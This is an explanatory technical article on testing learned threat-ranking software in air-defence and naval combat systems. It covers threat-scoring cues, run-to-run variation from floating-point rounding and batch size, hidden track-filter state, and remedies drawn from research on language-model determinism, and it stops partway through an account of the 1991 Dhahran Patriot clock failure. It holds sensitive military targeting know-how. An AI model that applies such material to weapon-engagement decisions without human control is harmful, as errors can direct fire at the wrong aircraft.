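# Testing learned threat-ranking systems: repeatability, small input changes and the limits of exhaustive testing

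## What a threat-ranking component does and what "non-deterministic" means

A threat-ranking component is software in an air-defence or naval combat system that ranks detected objects by how dangerous they are. It scores each object, sorts the objects by score, and passes the list to an operator or to the software that proposes weapons. Some components calculate the scores using hand-written rules, while others, known as learned components, use parameters fitted to data during training.

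Learned components are hard to test because the same input may not give the same output, a slight change in a sensor reading may reorder the list, and there are far more possible scenes than anyone could test. Only the first of these problems is properly called "non-deterministic". People tend to use the word for all three, and a tester who misnames the problem will look for the wrong cause.

### From sensor to weapon

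A threat-ranking component works on tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of one detected object, with its position, speed, heading, type and identity. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes how ground-based air defence processes tracks. Each radar or other sensor produces its own tracks, and a track-management process fuses them into a single track per aircraft. An operator can correct this track by hand, for instance by changing the aircraft's type. Typically only hostile and unknown tracks go on to threat evaluation, where the component gives each track a threat score, in this paper a number between 0 and 1, and ranks the tracks from highest score to lowest. A weapon-assignment process then proposes which weapon should engage which aircraft. The fire-control operator considers the proposals and, if he or she agrees, sends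 an engagement order to a firing unit.

Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, describes much the same sequence aboard a warship, where the ranking comes between identifying a contact and proposing a weapon. Warfare officers can run the ranking manually or automatically. Hammond notes that a person in the loop may catch a wrong decision but may also take too long.

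Every step after the first uses estimates. A typical medium-range surveillance radar has a range accuracy of 20 to 100 metres and takes a new reading every two to four seconds (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008, *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*).

In an invented scene with ten tracks, A to J, track A has a threat score of 0.71, track B has 0.69, and the other eight score lower. The margin, or difference in score, between A and B is 0.02. Whether their order matters depends on how the system assigns weapons. In what Roux and van Vuuren call the threat-by-threat approach, the software goes down the list and gives each threat in turn the best weapon for it. If one launcher is the best choice against both A and B but can engage only one of them, it goes to A, which ranks first. If the scores then shift to 0.69 for A and 0.70 for B, the two tracks swap places and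 the launcher goes to B, though neither aircraft need have done anything remarkable. The other common approach assigns weapons to all the threats together to get the best overall result. A swap then need not change any assignment, although the scores may still enter the calculation.

### The cues behind a score

*A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data* (Çöçelli and Arkın, 2017) lists sixteen cues for judging aircraft, drawn from earlier research. They include distance, speed, altitude, heading, recent manoeuvres, radar emissions, whether the aircraft keeps to an airlane, and its reply to an "identify friend or foe" query. This query is an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer correctly.

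Hammond groups such cues into proximity, capability and intent. Sensors supply most of the information needed to assess proximity and capability. Intent is largely a matter of judgement. For example, a fast aircraft heading for a ship may be attacking it, or may be an airliner whose route passes overhead.

Many scorers rely on the closest point of approach, which is where an aircraft will come nearest to the defended asset if neither changes speed or direction. If **r** is the aircraft's position relative to the asset and **v** is its relative velocity, the time to that point is −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|². In Hammond's worked example, the aircraft is at (2, 3) with velocity (5, 3), and the asset is stationary at (3, 5). So **r** is (−1, −2), the time is 11/34, or 0.32 seconds, and the aircraft passes 1.2 units from the asset. Hammond then adds the 0.21 seconds the aircraft would need to turn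 at that point and fly straight at the asset. The total, 0.53 seconds, is the "time before hit".

All of this assumes straight flight. When the aircraft turns, the closest point moves, sometimes a long way.

### Scores from written rules

The simplest scorer is a set of if-then rules. One of Hammond's sample rules gives threat level 3 to an aircraft that has no flight plan and makes no evasive manoeuvre. Rules can also produce a graded score. One rule that Roux and van Vuuren propose in their 2008 design takes the dot product of two unit vectors, one in the aircraft's direction of flight and the other pointing from the aircraft to the asset. The score is 1 if the aircraft is heading straight for the asset and falls towards 0 as its course turns away. An aircraft flying away scores 0. Other rules in the design convert the time to reach the asset, or the distance at which the aircraft will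 pass it, into a number between 0 and 1.

When there are several assets to defend, the design multiplies an aircraft's threat score for each asset by that asset's priority weight, then adds the results. An aircraft that scores 0.9 against a power station with weight 0.6, and 0.2 against a bridge with weight 0.4, gets an overall score of 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62.

Çöçelli and Arkın, who work at the Turkish defence company Aselsan, use a weighted sum of cue scores. For aircraft, time before hit counts most, then speed, manoeuvre, heading and distance. They took the rough order of importance from naval studies, then adjusted the weights after running simulated scenarios. This is a kind of fitting by hand, so the line between written and learned scorers is less sharp than it sounds. The practical difference is that a person can redo a five-term sum on paper and identify the term that ranked one threat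 above another.

### A learned scorer

*Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to produce threat scores. This published study is more useful here than a fielded system because manufacturers usually keep the inner workings of fielded systems secret.

They collected 223 target cases from 56 earlier studies and described each case by 26 criteria, which makes 5,798 values. The literature supplied 1,552 of these. They estimated the other 4,246, or 73 per cent, by taking the average or median from cases that were similar on related criteria. They also weighted each criterion by how often earlier studies had used it. Distance to the air-defence system, which 49 studies used, has the largest weight, 0.133. The weights therefore reflect how popular a criterion is among researchers, which may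 well go together with how much it bears on danger but is not the same thing.

Taşdemir and Atan trained the network to predict a combined score for each case. They multiplied the threat score from the original study by their own weighted sum of the criteria and took the square root, so a case with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would get about 0.69. The network has 26 inputs, a hidden layer of ten units and one output, which implies 281 adjustable parameters. The training set, 70 per cent of the data, had only about 156 cases. Taşdemir and Atan took the usual precautions against overfitting, such as stopping the training early, but that is still little data for a network of this size.

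They report mean squared errors between 0.0005 and 0.0072. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.02 to 0.08 on the scale of the scores. Their preferred configuration had a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the test data, or a typical error of 0.05. That is a respectable fit, but the scores being fitted were a blend of earlier authors' scores and a formula, not measurements of how dangerous the aircraft were.

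Mean squared error is also of little use for judging whether the threats are in the right order. Taşdemir and Atan ran the trained network on five simulated aircraft and got scores of 0.7303, 0.6380, 0.6318, 0.6279 and 0.5904. The middle three lie within about 0.01 of each other, a fifth of the typical error. Their order may still be right, since errors that shift all three scores by the same amount don't change it, but a tester would have to measure the order directly to find out. For these five aircraft, 11 of the 26 criteria were also blank and had to be estimated, including distance to the air-defence system, the criterion with the largest weight.

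Taşdemir and Atan say that they have not yet fully tested the model's response to noisy, incomplete data in real time. They also call the model dynamic. Its scores change because the tracks change; the procedure they give for using the model ends with the trained network producing a score, and no step changes the network's parameters. This differs from an adaptive component, whose parameters keep changing during use and which is much harder to test.

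### When there is no agreed right order

In the same study, Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target by priority. The experts disagreed widely, and Taşdemir and Atan, who remark on the large standard deviations, used the average and median of the rankings.

This disagreement is a problem for testers, who would like to compare the component's list with a reference ranking that everyone accepts as correct. Averaging the experts' rankings may produce an order that no expert gave, or no order at all. For example, if three experts rank three targets ABC, BCA and CAB, every target has an average rank of two. The disagreement is probably not limited to these 38 people. Roux and van Vuuren had already called threat evaluation a poorly defined process, because it tries to reproduce the thinking of operators, who think differently from one another.

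If half the qualified officers would rank B above A, the component is not wrong to do the same. A tester can still score the component on pairs where the officers agree, such as a bomber closing fast and an aircraft flying away. Testing repeatability requires no reference ranking, because the tester only compares the component's output with its earlier output.

### Four things that testers call non-determinism

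Marin Ivezic, in *Testing AI in Defense*, recalls that in about 2003 a defence contractor hired his team to test a component that took in radar tracks and camera feeds, suggested actions to an operator, and in some modes could start a response by itself. In some scenarios, one extra vehicle on the radar could change the recommendation or the order of threats. He writes that the component felt "quasi non-deterministic" to the testers. This is a consultant's recollection of a system he is not allowed to name, and outsiders can't check it, but it shows how easily people use the word "non-deterministic" loosely.

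A deterministic component gives the same output whenever the complete input, the internal state and the computing environment are the same. That output can still be wrong, and a fixed rule can repeat the same error each time. Ivezic cites the Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, and describes the Patriot as a relatively simple system with set algorithms.

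A component can output a probability and still be deterministic. Hammond works through a small Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, in which a target's capability and apparent intent give a 66.1 per cent chance that it is a threat. Repeating the calculation with the same probability tables gives the same result. Papers in this field often use "deterministic" to mean that a model contains no probabilities, so testers should check which meaning is intended.

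What, then, might a tester have seen?

In **run-to-run variation**, the tester supplies the same ten tracks twice and gets different outputs, such as 0.71 for track A the first time and 0.70 the second. If the internal state and the machine were also the same, the component is not deterministic. The software may draw random numbers, or the hardware may round its sums differently from run to run, sometimes depending on what else it is computing.

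**Hidden state.** Here too the tester replays the recording and gets a different list, but this time the recording lacks something that affects the output, such as how long the system had been running or the earlier history of a track. This can happen in a system that involves no learning. Besides their weighted sum, Çöçelli and Arkın have a step that marks a track as a threat or not, and each time it runs, it starts from its own previous result. In one of their simulations, a vessel approached and then turned away. Its threat score dropped at once, but the mark stayed on for a while. A tester who fed in only the last moments of that scene, from a fresh start, could well see no mark. Including the previous result in the recording would remove the discrepancy.

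**Changed parameters.** The component scored the same tracks with different parameters because somebody retrained it or loaded another version between the two runs, or because it is adaptive and changed itself. Taşdemir and Atan list two results for the same data split and the same size of network, with test errors of 0.0025 and 0.0027. They divided the data at random, so training twice on the same 223 cases need not produce the same network, and two networks with such similar overall errors can still rank A and B differently. The same problem occurs with a hand-written scorer when an engineer edits a weight and forgets to change the version number.

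**Sensitivity** is how much the output changes for a given small change in the input. A fully deterministic component can still be very sensitive. The heading rule from the 2008 design, for example, has no learned parts and always gives the same scores for the same inputs, but a small change in course can reorder its list. Suppose A is flying 44.8 degrees off the direct line to the asset and B is flying 46.4 degrees off. The rule gives them 0.71 and 0.69, the scores in the scene. If the estimate of A's course then shifts by two degrees, to 46.8, A's score falls to 0.68 and B moves to the top of the list.

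The first three cause different outputs from what the tester believes is the same input, whereas sensitivity always involves a changed input, even if it changed by only two degrees.

By that standard, Ivezic's evidence suggests sensitivity to input changes, since an extra vehicle on the radar is a different input. He also describes a run in which the component recommended an alert on a target approaching a checkpoint, and a "slightly tweaked" replay in which it did not. His team may also have seen true run-to-run variation, but to show it they would have had to replay exactly the same input, and he does not report that they did. He describes the component as a web of weighted factors and says only that a learning algorithm was possible, so it may have been no more learned than Çöçelli and Arkın's weighted sum.

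## Check whether the same input gives the same output

In the first test, the tester records everything that went into one ranking, runs it through the component many more times, and looks for differences in the output. Finding the cause of a difference is harder than detecting it and takes some knowledge of how computers add numbers.

Most recent research on this problem concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because users noticed that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. A threat scorer is far smaller, but it also multiplies inputs by fitted parameters and adds up the results.

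### Record and replay

The input includes the hardware and software settings as well as the recording of the ten tracks. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models on rented graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. With one exception, repeated runs matched to the last bit when Cankaya kept the same GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs, and batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Runs on two cards of the same GPU model also matched. A major update to the software libraries changed the language model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent.

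Most of these conditions stay the same while a system is running, so the tester can record them once. Batch size may change from second to second, but logging it takes only one whole number per calculation. For a threat-ranking component, the tester should also save the order in which the tracks arrived, the exact parameter file, the seed (starting value) of any random-number generator, and the component's internal state, which needs its own procedure.

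The replay has three stages:

1. Replay the recording on an idle machine with nothing changed.
2. Replay it while the machine is busy, and with different batch sizes.
3. Replay it on a second machine of the same type, then on every other type of machine that will run the component.

If the outputs differ in stage 1 and the internal state was the same each time, the component is not deterministic. If they differ only in stage 2, the load or the batch size affects the scores and counts as hidden state unless the recording includes it. If they differ only in stage 3, the difference comes from the hardware or the software installed on it.

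For stage 2, the tester can pad the batch with dummy tracks and ignore their scores. This works only if the component scores each track separately. If it uses the whole scene to score each track, the dummy tracks change the input, so the test no longer compares outputs for the same input.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, used much the same method on language models. They chose ten test questions at random, ran them in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 alongside other random questions, and repeated each setting 50 times. A tester should try more batch sizes than that, because Cankaya found that some neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results while others did not. Matching results at two sizes are therefore weak evidence that a third will match. If the component may have to score up to 64 tracks at once, it is worth trying all 64 sizes.

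### Compare the scores before the rankings

The scores behind a ranked list can change while the list stays the same, so comparing only the lists the operator sees can miss differences between runs.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran language models with deliberate mistakes in their settings and compared the text with that of a correct copy. With the minor mistakes, over 95 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) were often identical, so the chosen words alone gave little evidence that anything was wrong.

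Comparing scores also takes fewer runs than comparing rankings. On a busy machine, the last digit of a score may change in nearly every run, while the swap in ranking this could cause may appear in only one run out of several hundred. The tester should compare the stored bits, because a display that rounds to two decimal places will hide the difference.

The size of these score changes determines which pairs of tracks could swap. If no score moves by more than δ from its recorded value, two tracks can swap only if their margin is 2δ or less. For example, tracks A and B have a margin of 0.02, so replay variation will not make them swap if it never moves a score by more than a millionth.

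Many networks end with a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and this step can also hide variation. Fu and colleagues found that the function's inputs varied by about the same amount everywhere, but the output probabilities varied much more in the middle of the range than near 0 or 1. This is because the function is steepest in the middle. For the usual two-class version, the slope at an output of s is s(1 − s), which is 0.21 at 0.7 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The same small input error therefore moves a score of 0.99 about a twentieth as far as it moves a score of 0.7.

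Before any rounding, the squeeze doesn't change which of two numbers is larger. Two tracks that both score about 0.99 may therefore swap places between runs even though their scores look steady, and these are probably the tracks that matter most. If the scorer has such a step, the tester should record the numbers before and after it.

### How many repeats to run

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester needs

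(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a fault that appears in 1 per cent of runs, the formula gives 2.9957 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs. For rare faults, the formula gives roughly 3/*p*. A fault that appears in one run out of 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs, which take half a minute if each replay takes a hundredth of a second.

Ten repeats can easily miss a rare fault. Even the 50 that Fu and colleagues used would have only about a 40 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, though 50 is reasonable for their purpose, which was to measure the usual spread.

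If 299 runs all agree, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below 1 per cent under the conditions of the test. A fault that occurs only on a busy machine will not appear on an idle one, however many runs are done. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and 299 replays in the same quiet minute are not really independent. The tester should do all 299 runs under each load the component will face, and on scenes with close scores as well as easy ones. Batch-size effects usually need only a few runs per size, since they tend to appear every time or not at all.

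### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a decimal example with three significant digits, in which the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250.

Machine learning often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which seven bits hold the fractional digits. Between 0.5 and 1, it can store only multiples of 1/256, which are about 0.0039 apart. Between 1 and 2, the gap doubles to about 0.0078.

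Each floating-point addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total (floating-point addition is not associative). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16 as an example. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.0.

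Longer sums have more possible totals, depending on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. The computer produced 102 different answers, all close to zero.

Rounding can make a ranking change between runs even when the scores don't. Suppose two tracks score 0.712 and 0.710. In units of 1/256 these are 182.27 and 181.76, so in bfloat16 both become 182/256, or 0.7109375. Their order then depends on the sorting software's rule for ties, which is often to keep tied items in the order they arrived. If two radars report almost together, that order may differ from one run to the next, and so will the ranking. A tester who compares the scores first will see that they are identical and know to check the sorting.

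The danger from ties is greatest at the top of the scale, where every score above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. The fix is easy, but someone has to choose a sensible tie-breaking rule, such as putting the track with the shorter time to the asset first, and write it down. Fixed-rule systems need such a rule too, because if-then rules that sort aircraft into a few threat levels often produce ties.

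Bfloat16 can also make small errors larger. A score just below 0.7129 rounds to 0.7109, and one just above it rounds to 0.7148, so a tiny difference that crosses this boundary changes the stored score by 0.0039. The three middle aircraft in Taşdemir and Atan's simulation, at 0.6380, 0.6318 and 0.6279, would round to three neighbouring bfloat16 values. If one of them moved a single step toward another, the two would tie.

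### Why batch size changes the order of addition

A GPU has many processors, and its software tries to keep them all busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the consequence using the example of a two-processor GPU adding up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d.

If there is only one row to add, the software splits it between the two processors. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. If there are four rows, the software can keep both processors busy without splitting any rows, so each processor takes whole rows and adds a, b, c and d from left to right.

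For example, suppose a is 1 and the other three are each 0.003, in bfloat16. From left to right, 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1, as does each later addition, so the total is 1. With the split, c + d is 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078125. The totals differ for the same row only because the number of other rows in the batch changed. Real GPUs are usually more accurate than this because many keep the running total in 32 bits and round to bfloat16 at the end, but the total can still differ in its last bits.

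Software is batch-invariant if one request's result does not depend on how many others the machine computes with it, and most fast software lacks this property. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a test of plain matrix multiplication, the main operation in nearly every neural network, using NVIDIA's standard library with six matrix sizes on three types of GPU. In every case, the first row's result differed from its single-request value at eleven of the twelve batch sizes, and the twelfth was presumably the single request itself.

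These differences are not random, because at any one batch size the same row gives the same result each time. *CertiSum* (2026) reports a test of a language model running in a "deterministic" bfloat16 mode on 32 questions. The model repeated its answers exactly when it received each question alone again. When it received the questions in batches of four, 3 of the 32 answers changed, which a tester who only repeated the single questions would have missed.

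### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed how far such differences can spread. It gave a large language model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It used greedy settings, meaning that the model always took the most probable next token and drew no random numbers, so in theory every text should have been the same. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

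All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave "New York City". This is a real example of a rare fault, one that appears in 0.8 per cent of runs. A tester would need 373 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and would miss it 85 per cent of the time with 20 runs.

The company then replaced the model's arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

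### Are parallel threads to blame?

Many people had a different explanation. A GPU runs thousands of threads, or strands of work, at once. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first and can change with each run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from a recent paper as an example of this view, and the same words appear in Yuan and colleagues.

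The company accepts that this can happen but argues that it isn't why language models' outputs vary. Its simplest evidence is a short program that multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical results every time, even though the GPU runs many threads at once. Programmers have mostly stopped using first-come, first-served addition in these routines because they can combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The company attributes the variation to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

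If batch size is the cause, a tester can make a replay exact by adding the batch size to the log. No log could do this if threads were the cause, because nobody can record a race between threads.

Later evidence mostly supports Thinking Machines Lab, though its claim that the model's calculation always repeats under fixed conditions is too strong. Cankaya's exception was a routine for unpacking compressed parameters, which added numbers in the order they arrived and gave different results on each run. Switching to another routine fixed the problem. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a rerun inside the same process matched at only 30 per cent of positions. A setting meant to enforce determinism did not help, but disabling one routine in cuDNN, an NVIDIA software library, made every position match. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes a method for making language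 models repeatable, excludes the same cuDNN routine because its results do not repeat.

Yuan and colleagues compared different set-ups, so their experiments can't show whether a single set-up gives the same output each time it receives the same input. A tester can check this for a particular component in a few minutes with stage 1 of the replay.

### What happens when the hardware changes

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on mathematics and programming problems in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). As in the Feynman test, the models drew no random numbers.

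In bfloat16, the worst affected model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The test set had only 30 mathematics problems, so this amounts to about three answers. The length of the model's answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. This model writes out long chains of reasoning. The accuracy of a model that answers more directly had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on the same problems.

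With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 23 fractional bits compared with seven in bfloat16, the spread in both accuracy and length on those 30 problems fell to zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, 2.2 per cent of the answers still differed at some point from one configuration to another, compared with over 90 per cent in bfloat16. Extra precision makes it less likely that a rounding error changes the outcome, but the order of addition can still vary.

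Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches when comparing hardware set-ups, while Fu and colleagues found more with large batches when repeating runs with different other inputs in the batch. A tester shouldn't assume that either small or large batches are safe.

### What carries over to a threat scorer

Both the Feynman experiment and the 12-configuration study used language models, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their findings may not fully generalise to other kinds of network.

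The dramatic figures for language models almost certainly don't apply to a threat scorer like Taşdemir and Atan's. A language model feeds each token it chooses back into its next calculation, so one different word can lead to a completely different page. The scorer produces one number per track, so a difference in the last digit of a score doesn't affect later scores unless the component uses old scores to compute new ones.

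Yuan and colleagues trace the differing texts to near ties between the two most probable tokens, where a tiny error reversed their order. A tiny error can also reverse the order of two tracks with nearly equal scores.

A combat system's dedicated computer has no outside customers whose requests could change the batch size, but if the component scores all its tracks together, the batch size still changes with the number of tracks. When an eleventh aircraft appears, the last bits of A's and B's scores may change, even though the network calculates each score from that track's data alone. Scores can also vary on an ordinary processor. Thinking Machines Lab notes that some routines for ordinary processors handle part of a list with one kind of instruction and the rest with another, and that the two may round differently. With ten tracks, a routine might use one kind for the first eight and the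 other for the last two.

A hand-written weighted sum also uses floating-point numbers. If it has five terms and one processor always adds them in the same order, it will give the same answer every time. The answer may change if an engineer recompiles the code with settings that let the compiler reorder the additions. Learned components are more exposed to such changes because their sums are longer and developers usually run them on fast libraries written by somebody else.

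A small scorer, however, is much easier to make repeatable. Taşdemir and Atan's network has 281 parameters, which take up about a kilobyte in 32-bit form, so it doesn't need bfloat16 or batching to run quickly. The developer can avoid most of the problems in this section by scoring each track alone, in 32 bits, with one fixed routine. A large network that works from raw radar or camera data would be closer to the language models, and the extra time and memory these remedies require would start to matter.

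### The remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The software then can't use the fastest method for each size, and Zhao and colleagues found that this cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74 per cent. In *LLM-42* (2026), output fell by 56 per cent when one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch to use the slower routines. The slowdown depends heavily on how well the routines are written. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that its own version adds a few per cent to the time spent on matrix multiplication.

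Another way is to keep the fast routines and fix the batch size. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most routines give a row the same result anywhere in the batch if the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore always runs a full batch while the model writes its answer, filling empty places with padding. They report 15 to 324 per cent more output than with batch-invariant routines. *BlockLock* also relies on a fixed batch shape. This method would suit a threat scorer well. The scorer could always process 64 tracks, most of them blank, so an eleventh aircraft would not change the arithmetic for the first ten. The developer would have to check that a track's place in the batch makes no difference, and decide how to handle more than 64 tracks.

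The simplest change is to use more precise arithmetic. For a language model, 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and twice the time. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before use. This needed 34 per cent less memory than the full 32-bit version and was almost as stable.

Whole-number arithmetic avoids this problem because integer addition gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the space available. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical outputs from a language model on two different families of processor, ARM and x86-64, which batch-invariant routines don't guarantee. However, somebody has to convert the model, and the converted model is slightly different. In an image test, the integer and floating-point versions picked out exactly the same pixels,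 but their raw outputs differed by up to 0.049. In a threat scorer, a difference like that could permanently swap two close tracks, so the tester would have to treat the converted scorer as a new version. The paper does not claim to match the speed of well-optimised floating-point software.

### When exact equality is too much to ask

Sometimes the machines have to differ, as when a navy's ships have two generations of computer. A test that required identical bits from both would always fail. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR for a similar situation, in which a customer wants to check that a company is running the language model it claims to run.

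The checker runs the same input through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed. Wherever the company's token differs from the trusted copy's, the checker measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own token, so a near-tie counts much less than a large gap. The checker averages the gap over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set by calibration runs on set-ups that everyone accepts as correct.

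A tester could adapt this to rankings by replaying each scene on a trusted machine and adding up the differences between that machine's scores for every pair of tracks that swapped order. A swap between tracks scored 0.9 and 0.2 would then add 0.7 to the total, compared with 0.002 for tracks scored 0.712 and 0.710.

DiFR detected large faults reliably. When the company's copy used parameters compressed to 4 bits, DiFR could distinguish it from an unaltered copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small faults were harder to detect. For one model, after calibration on several types of GPU, the basic method missed a small change in how randomly the model chose its words and a bug that picked at random between the top two candidates for 1 per cent of tokens. Both became detectable when the trusted copy ran on the same hardware, or when the checker gave more weight to rare large differences.

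Someone also has to decide which set-ups count as correct. Karvonen and colleagues left one widely used program out of their main calibration for that model because its fault-free results varied as much as those of a copy with a real fault. Including it would have raised the threshold and hidden such faults. An average over many scenes also can't show that any particular ranking is reliable, which is a serious limitation if one wrong ranking can send a missile at the wrong aircraft.

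### Deterministic software in 2026

Early in 2026, *LLM-42* still described running language models deterministically as largely confined to debugging and verification. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running these models, now offer modes meant to guarantee deterministic output. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both by comparing the complete raw output bit by bit while they changed the batch size, split the input into pieces of different lengths, and reused or discarded stored intermediate results.

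On the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. In some cases the software still chose a different routine depending on the length of the longest input in the batch. Qin and colleagues don't call these failures bugs, because the modes may work as their designers intended. But the name "deterministic" isn't evidence that a setting will make output repeatable on a model nobody has tested with it.

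Their own program, Vosti, gave matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that its results do not depend on the batch or on stored results. The proof accounts for the order of operations on the GPU, which some other verifiers ignore, but it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly and covers only one GPU. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, though its throughput while the model writes its answer was 1.4 to 3.2 times that of vLLM's deterministic mode.

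Getting the same output each time doesn't show that the output is right. As Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zero would be deterministic.

### Should the output always be the same?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's real output is a set of probabilities, and that forcing the model to give the same answer every time hides its uncertainty. If a model gives one word a probability of 50 per cent and another 49.9 per cent, always choosing the more probable word makes the answer look as definite as one with a probability of 99 per cent. The paper also reports that testing a single deterministic answer underestimates rare dangerous outputs, which appear only when the tester draws many answers.

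A threat-ranking system that puts the same track first every time may lead an operator to think the order is certain, even when the top two tracks score 0.712 and 0.710.

Variation between runs on the same input is a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. Fu and colleagues found about as much variation in models with 270 million parameters as in models with 12 billion. It comes from the arithmetic and would occur even if the aircraft's identity were certain. The component can show the operator that a decision is close by displaying the margin, which it can compute identically every time.

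Investigators also need repeatability after a wrong engagement, so that they can feed in the recorded tracks and watch the component make the same mistake. If the result depends on a computing load that was not recorded, they may get the correct ranking on every attempt and learn nothing about the mistake. Qin and colleagues make the same point about operators who need to reproduce a single request. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, for checking new versions against old ones, and for some audits.

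In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues distinguish random draws that a designer intended from unintended differences caused by rounding, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. Some scorers use random draws on purpose, for instance to measure how much a score changes when parts of the network are switched off. Such a component should log the seed. The tester can then replay one seed to reproduce a ranking, and run a few hundred different seeds to see how often A and B change places.

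## Account for hidden state, retraining and learning in use

A replay tests repeatability only if every run starts with the same internal state and the same parameters. Recording the radar's latest readings does not guarantee either. The component may store earlier readings, and its clock may have been running for days. Its parameters may also have changed since the recording, either because someone retrained it or because it retrains itself.

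### Why one frame is not the whole input

A frame is the set of sensor readings from one moment. Because readings are noisy, most systems pass them through a track filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. In its simplest form,

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction),

where the gain, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new reading.

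Suppose the filter predicts that track A is flying at 230 metres per second, the radar reads 250, and the gain is 0.4. The new estimate is 238. If a tester feeds the same frame to a freshly started system, the filter has no prediction and uses the reading of 250 as its estimate. The scorer then works from a speed 12 metres per second higher and may rank A differently, even though the two frames are identical.

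Each further reading removes 40 per cent of what remains of this difference, so after ten more readings it is below 0.1 metres per second. At two to four seconds per reading, that takes 20 to 40 seconds. The tester can start the replay a minute early to let the filter settle, then check that a longer warm-up gives the same scores.

A component may have several memories of this kind. *An Adaptive Real-Time Threat Severity Assessment System Using Machine Learning* (Nagamothu, Mahadev and Sai, 2026) describes TSAS, a neural-network threat scorer. TSAS smooths each track with a Kalman filter, a track filter that recalculates its gain at every step, and measures how much the strength of an aircraft's radar echo has varied over a trailing window of readings. The warm-up has to be long enough for the slowest of these memories.

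Warm-up does not help with a clock, because a clock error may grow for as long as the system stays on.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base had been running for over 100 hours and did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a loss of precision in the software's timekeeping.

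When a Patriot radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated where the missile should appear next and processed only that region, called the range gate. It treated an object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so a timing error put the gate in the wrong place.

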